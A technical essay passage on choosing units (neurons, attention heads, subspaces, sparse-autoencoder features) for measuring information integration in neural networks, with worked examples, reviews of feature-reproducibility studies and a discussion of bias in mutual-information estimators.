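Some parts of a network have preferred axes. The feedforward block applies a nonlinear function to each of its neurons separately, so rotating the activations before the function and rotating them back afterwards can change the result. For example, ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the vector counterclockwise by 45°, it becomes (√2, 0). ReLU leaves this unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1).

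*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) shows that reordering a block's hidden neurons leaves the output unchanged if the weights on both sides are rearranged to match. McCann adds that we can also rescale a ReLU neuron without changing the output, for example by doubling its incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones. Reordering doesn't affect a measure that considers every cut, but rescaling does if the researcher adds noise of a fixed size.

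Attention heads are also fixed up to their order, because each head calculates its attention weights separately. The coordinates inside a head are less fixed. A head compares positions by taking dot products between "query" and "key" vectors, and rotating both kinds of vector together leaves the dot products unchanged. Many current models limit this freedom by using position encodings that act on particular coordinates. The "value" vectors that a head passes on have a similar freedom. A whole head is therefore a more defensible unit than one of its coordinates, and some studies of trained language models use heads for this reason.

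World models can have more cell-like units. In *ARROW*, the network draws each of the state's 32 discrete variables from a separate distribution. One can reorder the variables or relabel their values, but a rotation that mixed two variables would produce invalid states. If the deterministic part of the state has gates that act on each coordinate separately, as in many recurrent networks, those gates also fix its axes. Other world models divide their state into object slots, vectors that are each meant to represent one object. The same weights usually process every slot, so the slots are separate units but their order is arbitrary. An object may occupy slot 2 in one run and slot 5 in another, so researchers have to match the slots before combining data across runs.

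| Unit | Changes that can leave the outputs the same |
|---|---|
| Coordinate of the residual stream | Any rotation of the whole stream |
| Feedforward neuron | Reordering; rescaling if the function is ReLU |
| Attention head | Reordering; many rotations inside the head |
| Discrete variable of a world model | Reordering; relabelling of values |
| Object slot | Reordering; in some designs, rotations inside the slot |

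Units such as neurons and slots are well defined but not necessarily meaningful. One neuron can respond to several unrelated features, and one slot can hold parts of two objects.

The weights also define directions within the residual stream. Each token has an unembedding vector that rotates with the stream, so the component of an activation along that vector doesn't depend on the axes. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) studied the direction of the token a model is about to predict. In 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, the activations were organised around this direction. A narrow region near it shaped the prediction, and the remainder was much larger. On prompts calling for a one-word answer, the narrow region had fewer than 20 effective dimensions.

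As candidate parts of a model, these two regions are neither fixed nor independent. The boundary between them moves with the predicted token, and Guda found that generation depended on the larger region at every step. The direction of the predicted token was also nearly perpendicular to the directions in which activations varied most (the principal components), which is a reason not to simply use those directions as units.

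### Searching for subspaces

Instead of accepting the given axes, a researcher can search for a subspace whose behaviour doesn't depend on the rest of the system. Lionel Barnett and Anil Seth formalised this idea as dynamical independence. Let y = Wx be a candidate, where W has fewer rows than x has coordinates. Using only the latest state, its dependence on the rest of the system is

D(W) = I(y′; x | y),

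which is how much the full state adds to what y already says about its own future. If D(W) is zero, y is dynamically independent. This is the same as zero driven individuality, except that the candidate is now any subspace and not just a set of given variables.

For Gaussian variables, the calculation needs only covariances:

D(W) = ½ log₂ [det Σ(y′|y) / det Σ(y′|x)].

Apart from a factor of two and the choice of logarithm, this measure is a one-step version of one that Barrett, Barnett and Seth (2010) recommend for groups of variables in *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance*. They prove that its value doesn't depend on the choice of axes within a group. The search is therefore over subspaces, and rotating the whole stream rotates the resulting subspaces in the same way.

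For the two nodes, the search finds both the sum and the difference, since D is zero for each. But the difference is pure noise. It doesn't depend on anything, including its own past, so it doesn't depend on the rest of the system. So the search must also set a minimum for the information y carries forward, which is its organismal individuality.

Linear systems with three or more dimensions always contain dynamically independent subspaces. If x′ = Ax + fresh noise, the next value of y = Wx depends only on the current y and noise whenever WA = BW for some matrix B, and every real matrix A with three or more dimensions has such a W with one or two rows. Finding an independent subspace is therefore expected, and its importance depends on how much information it carries. The test is even weaker if the subspace can change from one layer to the next. For a linear map, any W can then be chosen for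 the later layer and WA used for the earlier one, because WAx always predicts Wx′ as well as the full state x does.

Real networks are nonlinear, but researchers had applied dynamical independence only to linear systems, as Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) note in *SVD-based Causal Emergence for Gaussian Iterative Systems*. *Software in the natural world*, by Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), develops a more general theory. It distinguishes between the ability to predict a large-scale variable from its own past and the ability to control it through large-scale interventions alone. This distinction is relevant to neural networks because researchers can test control directly by overwriting activations.

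Liu and colleagues take another approach, based on singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the directions that a matrix stretches most. For x′ = Ax + noise with covariance Σ, they decompose

AᵀΣ⁻¹A.

Its singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … indicate how clearly a difference along each direction of the present state stands out from the noise one step later. Keeping the k strongest of n directions gives a simpler system. Its advantage, in nats of effective information per dimension, is at most

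(1/2k) Σ ln sᵢ (over the first k) − (1/2n) Σ ln sᵢ (over all n).

Effective information relies on a uniform distribution over some range of states, but the size of the range cancels in this difference. If the noise is equally strong in all directions, its overall strength cancels too, because changing it multiplies every singular value by the same factor. This is an advantage for deterministic networks, where the researcher has to invent the noise. The relative strength of the noise in different directions still affects the result.

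For the two nodes, the singular values are 0.64 for the sum and 0 for the difference, so the method keeps the sum and drops the difference, which is noise. But it doesn't directly test for individuality. If x₁′ is pure noise and x₂′ is 5x₁ plus noise, the strongest direction is x₁, because its present value has a large effect on the next state. However, all of that effect is on x₂, and the next value of x₁ is unrelated to its present one.

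Finding a good subspace doesn't settle the question of axes if one then compares it with its parts. Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, discuss a common score for a large-scale feature V:

Ψ = I(V;V′) − Σ I(Xᵢ;V′).

Like whole-minus-sum information, Ψ subtracts shared information once for each part. If V is the sum s and the nodes are the parts, each node provides 0.459 bits about s′, so Ψ is 0.737 − 0.918 ≈ −0.18 bits. If s and d are the parts, Ψ is zero. Sas and colleagues correct for the double counting by adding back the shared information. When this is measured by minimum mutual information, as in their examples, Ψ rises to 0.28 bits on the node axes but stays at zero on the s and d axes, so the result still depends on the choice of axes.

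Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for parts by finding directions along which the activations are as statistically independent of one another as possible. If the data are a mixture of independent sources, at most one of which is Gaussian, ICA can recover the sources up to order and scale. It fails for Gaussian data because, once we rescale the data to have equal variance in every direction, every rotation of the axes gives equally independent components. ICA therefore can't find the sum s and difference d of the two nodes from snapshots of their states. Versions that also use correlations over time can, because s is correlated with its own past and d isn't.

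Trained activations are often far from Gaussian, which makes it easier for ICA to identify directions. But ICA finds at most as many directions as the stream has dimensions, and networks may represent more features than that. Components that are independent at one step can also still influence each other at the next.

### Minimising integration over all axes

A more radical way to avoid choosing axes is to compute the integration for every possible set of axes and report the lowest value. This value cannot depend on the original coordinates, and the method seems consistent with integrated information, which is already measured across the weakest cut. But for the two nodes, the minimum is zero even though each node influences the other.

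Tegmark (2014), in *Consciousness as a State of Matter*, explored this definition for quantum systems, which have no physically preferred basis. His Φ is the mutual information between two parts at a single moment, minimised over all changes of basis. The minimum is often much lower than the value in the usual basis. A Bell pair, two particles in a maximally entangled state, has 2 bits of mutual information in the usual basis and a minimum of zero.

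Two ordinary bits that always agree share 1 bit of information, but relabeling their joint states can reduce this to zero. The joint state is 00 or 11, each half the time. If we relabel 11 as 01, the first bit is always 0 and the second is random, so the two are independent. From a numerical search, Tegmark concluded that no quantum state, however large, has more than about 0.25 bits of integration when integration is measured along the axes that minimize it. When the system was split into equal halves, the maximum fell from 0.252 bits with two quantum bits to 0.042 with twenty. He took this as a sign that this definition of integration needs to change or needs an additional principle.

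He also gives a classical example. A deuterium atom's nucleus and electron attract each other, so they are not independent. But if we describe an isolated atom by the position of its centre of mass and the relative positions of its particles, the motion of the centre of mass is completely independent of the rest. The sum and difference of the two nodes work in much the same way. In both cases, the interaction remains, but the new coordinates place all of it inside one part.

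Still, the minimum isn't always zero if we only allow rotations. Suppose that x₁′ = −0.8 x₂ + noise and x₂′ = 0.8 x₁ + noise, with independent noise of variance 1. The pair's current state gives 1.47 bits of information about its next state, but each node's current value gives none about its own next value, which depends only on the other node and noise. Rotating the axes doesn't change these equations, so whole-minus-sum information is 1.47 bits on every set of rotated axes. Minimizing over rotations can therefore distinguish coupling that depends on the choice of axes from coupling that doesn't.

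Even this result no longer holds if we allow any one-to-one recoding. We could combine x₁ and x₂ into a single number by alternating their digits, then make that number the first part and a constant the second. The first part would then carry all 1.47 bits. The same method works for any system, so the minimum could never be above zero.

A latent stream with hundreds of dimensions is likely to have some direction along which the activations hardly vary, or along which their present values barely predict their future ones. If such a direction also has little influence on the rest, the measured loss from cutting it off is close to zero, and so is the minimum over all cuts, however strongly the other directions interact. Requiring parts of equal size would help, but the search could still put many of these inactive directions in the same half.

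Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe a similar problem with unconstrained optimisation in *Finding emergence in data by maximizing effective information*. They train a neural network to find the simplified description of a system that has the highest effective information, but warn that maximising this directly can give trivial solutions. They therefore also require the description to predict the original variables to within a set error. This constraint wouldn't rule out any rotation, because rotations lose no information.

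A constraint for latents would have to exclude axes for some other reason, for example because no later layer reads from them separately or because they don't correspond to anything in the input. The second reason favours directions that represent recognisable features, and sparse autoencoders are the most common tool for finding those.

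## Superposition and sparse-autoencoder features as units

Directions that represent recognisable features would be better units than arbitrary axes. But a network can represent more features than its activations have dimensions, which is called superposition. In that case, no set of perpendicular axes has a separate coordinate for every feature. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a larger set of directions that need not be perpendicular.

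### Why feature directions overlap

A space with n dimensions has at most n mutually perpendicular directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that when there are more features than dimensions, some of their directions must overlap, so reading one feature picks up interference from others. The overlap can be slight. In 768 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.04, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical.

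Elhage and colleagues studied this in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) with small networks that squeeze a list of feature values f through a narrow layer x and try to recover it. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) writes the model as

x = Wf, f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b).

The off-diagonal entries of WᵀW measure the interference between features. When many features are active at once, the toy networks give the most important ones perpendicular directions and drop the rest. When features are rarely active, interference is rare too, and the networks store extra features along overlapping directions.

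### Three features in a plane

Suppose a network has two coordinates and three features. Each feature is on 10% of the time, independently of the others. For each feature that is on, the network adds a vector of length 1, and the three vectors point 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87).

| Features that are on | Probability | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
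| None, or all three | 73.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 8.1% | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 8.1% | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 8.1% | −0.5 | −0.87 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.9% | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.9% | 0.5 | −0.87 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.9% | −1 | 0 |

The coordinates are uncorrelated, because features 2 and 3 affect the first coordinate equally and push the second in opposite directions. A Gaussian estimate of their mutual information is therefore zero. But the coordinates are not independent. If the second is nonzero, the first is 0.5 or −0.5, and otherwise it is 0, 1 or −1. The first coordinate has an entropy of 1.22 bits, the second 0.86 and the pair 1.40. Their mutual information is therefore 1.22 + 0.86 − 1.40 = 0.68 bits, even though the features themselves are independent.

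Rotating the axes doesn't help. The coordinates stay uncorrelated at every angle, so the Gaussian estimate is always zero. At almost any other angle, each coordinate has a different value in every row of the table, so it identifies the row by itself and the exact figure rises to 1.40 bits. The error also affects measures of integration. If every feature keeps its state at the next step, whole-minus-sum information is −0.68 bits for the coordinates and 0 for the features.

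A simple readout recovers the features. For feature 1, take the component of the activation along (1, 0) and set negative values to zero. The result is 1 if only feature 1 is on, 0.5 if one other feature is also on, and 0 if feature 1 is off. The readout fails only when all three features are on, because their vectors then cancel. This happens once in 1,000 cases. Such readouts suppress interference but usually shrink some of the true values, as in the drop from 1 to 0.5 here.

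### Training a sparse autoencoder

In a real network nobody knows the feature directions in advance, so an SAE has to learn them from a large sample of activations. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write its two halves as

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc),

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec.

The encoder turns the activation x into a list of feature activations, usually many times longer than x. The decoder has one learned direction for each feature and adds up the directions of the active ones, weighted by their activations. Training minimises

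‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f(x)).

The first term is the reconstruction error. S is a penalty on codes that aren't sparse, and λ sets its weight.

Without a sparsity rule, the problem has no single solution. The three vectors in the plane add to zero, so raising all three feature activations by the same amount leaves x unchanged. The sparsest of these equivalent descriptions matches how the example was built.

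SAE designs differ mainly in this rule. The original design uses ReLU for σ and penalises the sum of the feature activations, which also makes them too small. TopK keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more features than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature.

### From features to cells

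Unlike a latent, SAE features would give us a fixed list of parts, each with only two states if we record just whether it is on or off. Each part's mutual information with anything else is then at most 1 bit, so we don't need to add noise to keep it finite. The joint states still practically never recur, since there are about 2⁶⁰⁰ ways to choose 64 active features out of 16,384.

Under BatchTopK, whether a feature is on for one token depends on which other tokens are in the batch. *MetaSAEs* (2026) removes this dependence by using 5 million tokens to fit a fixed threshold for each feature, so that the feature is on about as often as under BatchTopK.

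An SAE feature can be inactive even when the property it represents is present. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model texts that activated a feature, asked it to write similar ones, and checked whether the feature responded. They tested an SAE with about a million features on Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features that were easy to interpret, 82 responded to at most half of the new texts and 23 to at most a fifth. Human raters looked at a sample of the new texts that didn't activate the feature and judged 79% of them indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% for texts that had activated it. Average sensitivity, the share of new texts that activated a feature, was lower in SAEs with more features.

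The alternative to reducing features to on/off states is to keep their graded activations. In *LpWM* (2026), a world model with sparse, non-negative latents, the set of active units encodes the discrete regime of the dynamics, and the strength of their activations encodes the state within that regime. On/off states would lose the information carried by activation strength. But graded activations bring back the problem of infinite mutual information in deterministic networks. Their distribution is also awkward to work with, because they are exactly zero most of the time and continuous otherwise.

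Defining transitions between features also depends on the choice of time step. If each layer is a time step, a feature has no automatic successor, because researchers normally train a separate SAE for each layer, so they have to match features across layers by their directions. If each token is a time step, one SAE covers every position, but the earlier objections to using tokens as time steps still apply.

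Finally, an SAE leaves part of the activation unexplained. Leask and colleagues compared eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features. The largest had 128 times as many features as the smallest, but its reconstruction error was still 42% as large. The network computes its next state from the activation x, not the SAE's reconstruction x̂, so the features describe the state incompletely and the remainder x − x̂ acts as a hidden environment. A researcher could count the remainder as one more unit, which would be continuous and high-dimensional, or replace x with x̂ and rerun the network, which slightly changes the network being measured. With the largest of these SAEs, that replacement preserved 98% of the layer's contribution to prediction.

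### Training the same SAE twice

The cells of a cellular automaton are the same no matter who analyzes it. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tests whether SAE features have this property. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on the same feedforward block of the small language model Pythia 160M. Both received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only their random starting weights differed. Paulo and Belrose then paired the features one to one to maximize the pairs' average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

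Only 42% of the features passed. The share was 30% for SAEs with 131,072 features on the larger Llama 3 8B. Among nine SAEs on the Pythia block, about 35% of each SAE's features had no counterpart in the other eight. The rotation between separately trained models, described in the previous section, can't explain these mismatches, because the SAEs in each comparison were trained on the same model.

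Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more detailed and somewhat more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared in the other runs. Their test is more lenient because only the decoder directions have to match. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% reappeared in at most 5%. More training reduced the share of these unstable features, but it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

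The unstable features matter less to the network, since removing them damaged reconstruction and prediction much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Together they occupy a subspace that recurs from run to run, so they aren't pure noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 features had unrelated directions and 20 lay in a common plane. The 80 reappeared in almost every run, and the 20 only about a quarter of the time. Within the plane, one choice of directions works about as well as another, which is the previous section's problem of arbitrary axes on a smaller scale. For such features, the subspace is a better unit than any single direction in it.

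Stability also depends on the sparsity rule. With the original ReLU design, 81% of features were stable and only 0.3% unstable, but the SAE explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK. Choosing an SAE for its stability therefore leaves more variance to account for. In GPT-2, the features with a match in the next layer were mostly stable, which helps researchers follow units from layer to layer.

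An SAE can reconstruct activations well without learning reproducible features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, reconstruction was already fairly close to the reference at 5 million tokens, but only 2.2% of the features passed Paulo and Belrose's test. At 50 million tokens, 28.9% passed. Ghosh and colleagues recommend explicitly checking reproducibility whenever single features are the object of study, as they would be in a measurement of individuality.

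### Larger dictionaries

The number of features is another choice that could change the units. Leask and colleagues tested its effect by "stitching", or inserting features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already had that information, which is now added twice, so the new feature should replace an old one. In practice they sorted features by their similarity to the smaller SAE's directions, which predicted the effect fairly well. They found that small SAEs are incomplete. Of the 1,536 features in one GPT-2 SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the SAE half its size, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure".

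Large SAEs have a different problem, because their features can be combinations of simpler ones. Leask and colleagues examined this with a "meta-SAE", an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. It approximated each of 49,152 directions using about four of its own 2,304 features. The direction for Albert Einstein split into features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. To check these decompositions, they gave a language model the descriptions of the parts and asked which of five features the parts belonged to. It chose correctly in 73% of 1,000 cases, compared with 20% expected from guessing. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so many features may also contain something specific that simpler features don't capture.

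Sparsity encourages such combinations. With three colours and three shapes, a dictionary of six features needs two active features for a blue square, while a dictionary of nine features, one for each coloured shape, needs only one. If colour and shape are independent and all values are equally likely, cutting the six features into colours and shapes gives two groups that share no information. Exactly one of the nine features is on at a time, so every possible cut separates groups that share at least 0.50 bits. The information shared across the weakest cut therefore rises from 0 to 0.50 bits, although the network hasn't changed.

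Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, make the strongest case on the other side. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of a few "atomic" features and that all combinations of atoms occur. It follows that any smaller dictionary that describes the activations exactly must, for some inputs, use at least twice as many active features. An SAE that is too small for all the atoms should still recover the most common ones. If p_i is how often atom i is active and T(m) is the total frequency of all atoms beyond the m most common, an SAE with m features recovers every atom with

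p_i ≥ C · T(m),

where C is a constant. Features in small SAEs should then persist in all larger ones.

Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features. In the 4,096-feature SAEs, 73% of the feature directions for one model and 69% for the other had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their features, while principal components fitted to the same collections usually shared none and at most 15%. The largest SAE also separated features that a small one had mixed. For example, one feature in a 4,096-feature SAE responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films.

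The theory also predicts that a broad feature can disappear in medium-sized SAEs and return in larger ones. This happened with a feature for words that start with "a". The dip disappeared when the medium SAEs were allowed as many active features as the largest, so the cause may have been too strict a sparsity limit. The SAEs in the GPT-2 comparison had about 35 to 44 active features at every size, whereas Peng and colleagues raised the limit from 32 to 128 as their dictionaries grew. I expect this difference to account for some of the disagreement between the two studies, though nobody has run both designs on the same model.

 

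Even this theory leaves something open when one feature implies another, as "potatoes" implies "food". Let a₁ and z₁ be the direction and activation of the parent, and a₂ and z₂ those of the child. For any λ ≥ 0,

z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ = (z₁ + λz₂)a₁ + z₂(a₂ − λa₁).

The right-hand side is equally sparse but has a different child direction and a different parent activation. Only the pattern of which features are on or off is the same on both sides. For features in hierarchies, on/off states are therefore better defined than graded ones, although they discard information. The tests are also of limited use here because an embedding model produces one vector per text, with no sequence of states to follow.

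### Random baselines

Researchers usually judge SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations and how easy their features are to interpret. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tests whether good scores on these measures show that an SAE has found real features. The first test used artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some active far more often than others. Four SAE designs, each with the correct size and sparsity, explained 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

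For real activations, where nobody knows the true features, they trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B alongside three handicapped versions. One kept its random decoder directions throughout training, one kept its random encoder, and a "soft-frozen" one could move its decoder directions only as long as their cosine with the random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. The main comparison gives these scores:

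| Test | Trained SAE | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Predicting when a feature is on from its description | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Identifying a known concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact about a subject without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The close match comes mostly from the soft-frozen version. With a fully frozen encoder or decoder, the SAEs explained only about 60% of the variance and scored about 0.6 on changing facts. A cosine of 0.8 also lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves much room to learn in a space where random directions are almost perpendicular. Still, the tests barely distinguish a dictionary that was free to learn from one tied to random directions, so a high score is poor evidence that the features are the network's own units. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the tests,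 not a rejection of SAEs.

Reproducibility is a more demanding test of SAE features than interpretability. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the features could still get high interpretability scores, but a much smaller share of them was stable.

### Mixed and duplicate features

Averages over a dictionary can hide problems in the features that matter most. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) evaluated more than 600 SAEs and 28,000 features, and grouped the features by dominance, a feature's average share of the total feature activation. A language model was given a feature's description and asked to rank three texts by how strongly they activated the feature. It ranked all three correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% of the time for the rest, compared with about 17% for guessing. The gap is small,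 and two of the seven SAE designs didn't show it clearly, but one would have hoped for higher accuracy on the dominant features.

Dominant features also have more near-duplicates. Zhang and Wang counted pairs of features whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7. In the median SAE, features in the most dominant quarter belonged to 1.64 times as many such pairs as the average active feature.

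Some of these pairs are cases of what Zhang and Wang call feature sharding, in which an SAE splits one direction among features that are on in different contexts. In an SAE for Pythia 160M, one feature responded to "the" and another to possessive words such as "whose". In a sample of text, the first was on 316 times and the second 57 times, but they were on together only 7 times. Zhang and Wang then added each feature's direction to the activations at positions where both features were off, and the two directions had nearly the same effect on the model's predictions. Judged by their effect, the features are closer to one unit than their separate activity suggests. Among all pairs with similar directions, 21.5% were on at largely separate positions, and in 15.3% one feature was on mostly at positions where the other was also on.

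### Dependence that comes from the dictionary

Even if an SAE recovered every feature exactly, its units would still depend on one another, because many features are related by meaning. Suppose a parent feature such as "food" is on 10% of the time, and a child feature such as "potatoes" is on in half of those cases and only then. The child's entropy is 0.286 bits. Knowing the parent's state reduces this to 0.1 bits on average, because the child is uncertain only when the parent is on, and that uncertainty is 1 bit. The two features therefore share 0.19 bits. If both keep their states at the next step, their whole-minus-sum information is −0.19 bits. Neither value reflects an influence of one part of the network on another.

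Two child features that are never on together, each on 5% of the time, share only 0.004 bits. An SAE can turn a parent and child into such a pair through feature absorption, in which the parent stays off whenever a more specific child is on. Tian and colleagues give the example of a "math" feature that is off for algebra because an "algebra" feature is on instead. With absorption, "food" is on only for food other than potatoes, and the information it shares with the potato feature drops from 0.19 to 0.004 bits, again without any change in the network. Parent–child relations are common. Peng and colleagues found 114,762 such pairs in a single dictionary of 131,072 features.

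The sparsity rule itself creates statistical dependence between features. If exactly 64 of 16,384 features are active at every step, the number active in one half of the dictionary determines the number active in the other half. Even if the 64 features are chosen at random, the two halves share about 4 bits of mutual information.

Very strong dependence between features disappears from the measurement because two features that always occur together look like one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that no method based only on reconstruction can reliably separate them without further assumptions. Partial overlap can also make features hard to recover. In the experiments of *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025), an SAE training method clearly recovered the features only while a measure of their co-occurrence stayed below 1/√n, where n is the number of features.

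Some properties need more than one direction. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that Llama 3.1 8B represents days of the week, years, colours and temperatures along smooth curves and surfaces. Moving an activation along such a curve, for example from Wednesday to Thursday, changed the model's predictions smoothly. A few directions would be enough to span each shape, but the SAEs used many more features, most of which were active on only a limited part of the shape. Among the features for calendar years, some tracked the last digit, activating every ten years, while others tracked the decade.

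To find the features that belong to one shape, Bhalla and colleagues fitted an Ising model, borrowed from the physics of magnets, to the on/off states. With s_i = 1 if feature i is on and −1 if it is off,

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i),

where the first sum is over pairs. The term h_i accounts for how often feature i is on, and J_ij is the direct link between two features once all the others are taken into account. Features that jointly span a shape have positive links, and features that divide it into separate stretches have negative ones. In a test on colours, days and temperatures, these links and conditional co-activation separated the groups most clearly. The similarity of decoder directions didn't reveal them, and neither did the correlation between activations.

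Grouping features this way could give better units, such as one for "day of the week" instead of several fragments. However, if researchers group features by their dependence and then measure the dependence between groups, the grouping influences the result because it puts the strongest links inside the units. It would be safer to choose the groups using a separate set of texts and a criterion other than the one being measured.

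### Sparse features in world models

SAE features would suit world models better than transformers in one respect: a recurrent state evolves along a single time axis, so one SAE can encode it at every time step. The closest published case seems to be *Beyond Task Success* (2026), which trains TopK SAEs on robot-control models, including world-action models. It labels every activation by episode and time step, so its features form the kind of on/off history that a measure of individuality needs. But it also rescales each activation vector to a standard length before encoding it, which discards any information in the vector's original length.

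*LpWM* trains the world model itself to use sparse, non-negative latents, so it needs no separate SAE. The model predicts its next state directly from these units, which leaves no unexplained remainder, and the training objective favours particular axes. On the PushT task, this raised the success rate by up to 57% over a model with dense latents when both used predictors of intermediate capacity. For measuring integration or individuality, such latents are more promising than a dictionary fitted afterwards, although their units may still be fragments of larger features.

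### Useful without being canonical

An SAE can be useful even if it doesn't find the one correct list of features. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several sizes and pick the one that suits the task, and Paulo and Belrose regard SAE features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations. *Position* (2025) recommends SAEs for discovering unknown concepts. For that purpose, it hardly matters whether a feature appears in only one run, as long as someone can confirm it by other means.

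Measuring integration is more demanding because the result depends on the whole list of units, including the many nobody inspects. But the list doesn't have to be unique if different lists give the same result. A study could repeat its measurement using sparse autoencoders with different seeds, sizes and sparsity levels, add a soft-frozen baseline, and report the range of results.

An analysis could also use only stable features. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and kept those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the resulting dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. Stable features are also active more often, on an average of 0.44% of tokens compared with 0.18% for unstable ones. In a sample of 10,000 tokens, that is 44 occurrences instead of 18, which is still very few for estimating how two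 features depend on each other.

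## Bias in classical estimators of mutual information

The calculations so far have mostly used known probabilities. With a trained network, a researcher has only N recorded activation vectors and must estimate mutual information from them. Estimates vary from one sample to the next, but their bias (the difference between the average estimate and the true value) is often the bigger problem because repeating the measurement doesn't average it out. The bias also depends on the number of dimensions, so it doesn't cancel when a measure of integration subtracts the estimates for small parts from the estimate for a large whole.

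The three classical methods count samples in bins, assume a Gaussian distribution, or compare distances between neighbouring samples. Values in this section are in nats unless marked otherwise.

### Counting in bins

The simplest method divides the ranges of X and Y into bins and counts the samples in each. If n(i,j) samples fall in bin i of X and bin j of Y, with totals n_x(i) and n_y(j), the estimate is

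Î = Σ [n(i,j)/N] ln [N n(i,j) / (n_x(i) n_y(j))].

Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger note in *Estimating Mutual Information* that, for well-behaved densities, the binned estimate converges to the true value if the number of samples goes to infinity first and the bin size then goes to zero. With limited data, wide bins lower the estimate by hiding detail, and narrow bins raise it because each holds few samples. Even when X and Y are independent, the sample counts rarely match independence exactly, and the formula counts every mismatch as information. With N samples, B_x bins for X and B_y bins for Y, this raises the estimate by about (B_x − 1)(B_y − 1)/(2N) on average.

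For two single coordinates with ten bins each and 10,000 samples, the excess is only 0.004 nats. But if X and Y have five coordinates each, each variable has 100,000 bins, ten times the number of samples. When no two samples share a bin of X or a bin of Y, each term of the sum is (1/N) ln N and the estimate is ln N, or 9.2 nats (13.3 bits), whether or not X and Y are related. Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues (2023) benchmarked estimators with 10,000 samples per task in *Beyond Normal* and found histograms unusable once X and Y had four or more dimensions in total. Bins sized to hold equal numbers of samples do better, but Kraskov and colleagues point out that the resulting estimates still have systematic errors.

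Any method that assumes only a smooth density has a similar problem. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, give a short argument for this. Suppose every coordinate has a range of size A and the smallest features of the density have size a. To detect these features, the samples must cover every region of that size, so

N ≫ (A/a)^K,

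where K is the number of dimensions of X and Y together. Even if A is only twice a, 20 dimensions require far more than a million samples. For a 768-dimensional latent at two successive steps, K is 1,536 and the bound is about 10⁴⁶². Abdelaleem and colleagues say that many methods break down beyond about ten dimensions in total. Using fewer samples requires a stronger assumption about the data, such as a Gaussian distribution or a dependence that involves only a few hidden dimensions.

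### The Gaussian formula

For Gaussian variables, one calculates the covariances in the sample and inserts them into the formula for mutual information:

Î = ½ ln [det Σ̂(X) det Σ̂(Y) / det Σ̂(X,Y)].

This requires far fewer samples because the number of covariances grows only with the square of the dimension. But the estimate is too high on average, which is easiest to see for independent variables. Two independent coordinates have a true correlation of zero, but their correlation r in a sample has a mean square of about 1/N. The formula turns this into −½ ln(1 − r²) ≈ r²/2, which averages 1/(2N). If X has d₁ coordinates and Y has d₂, there are d₁d₂ such pairs, so

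bias ≈ d₁d₂/(2N).

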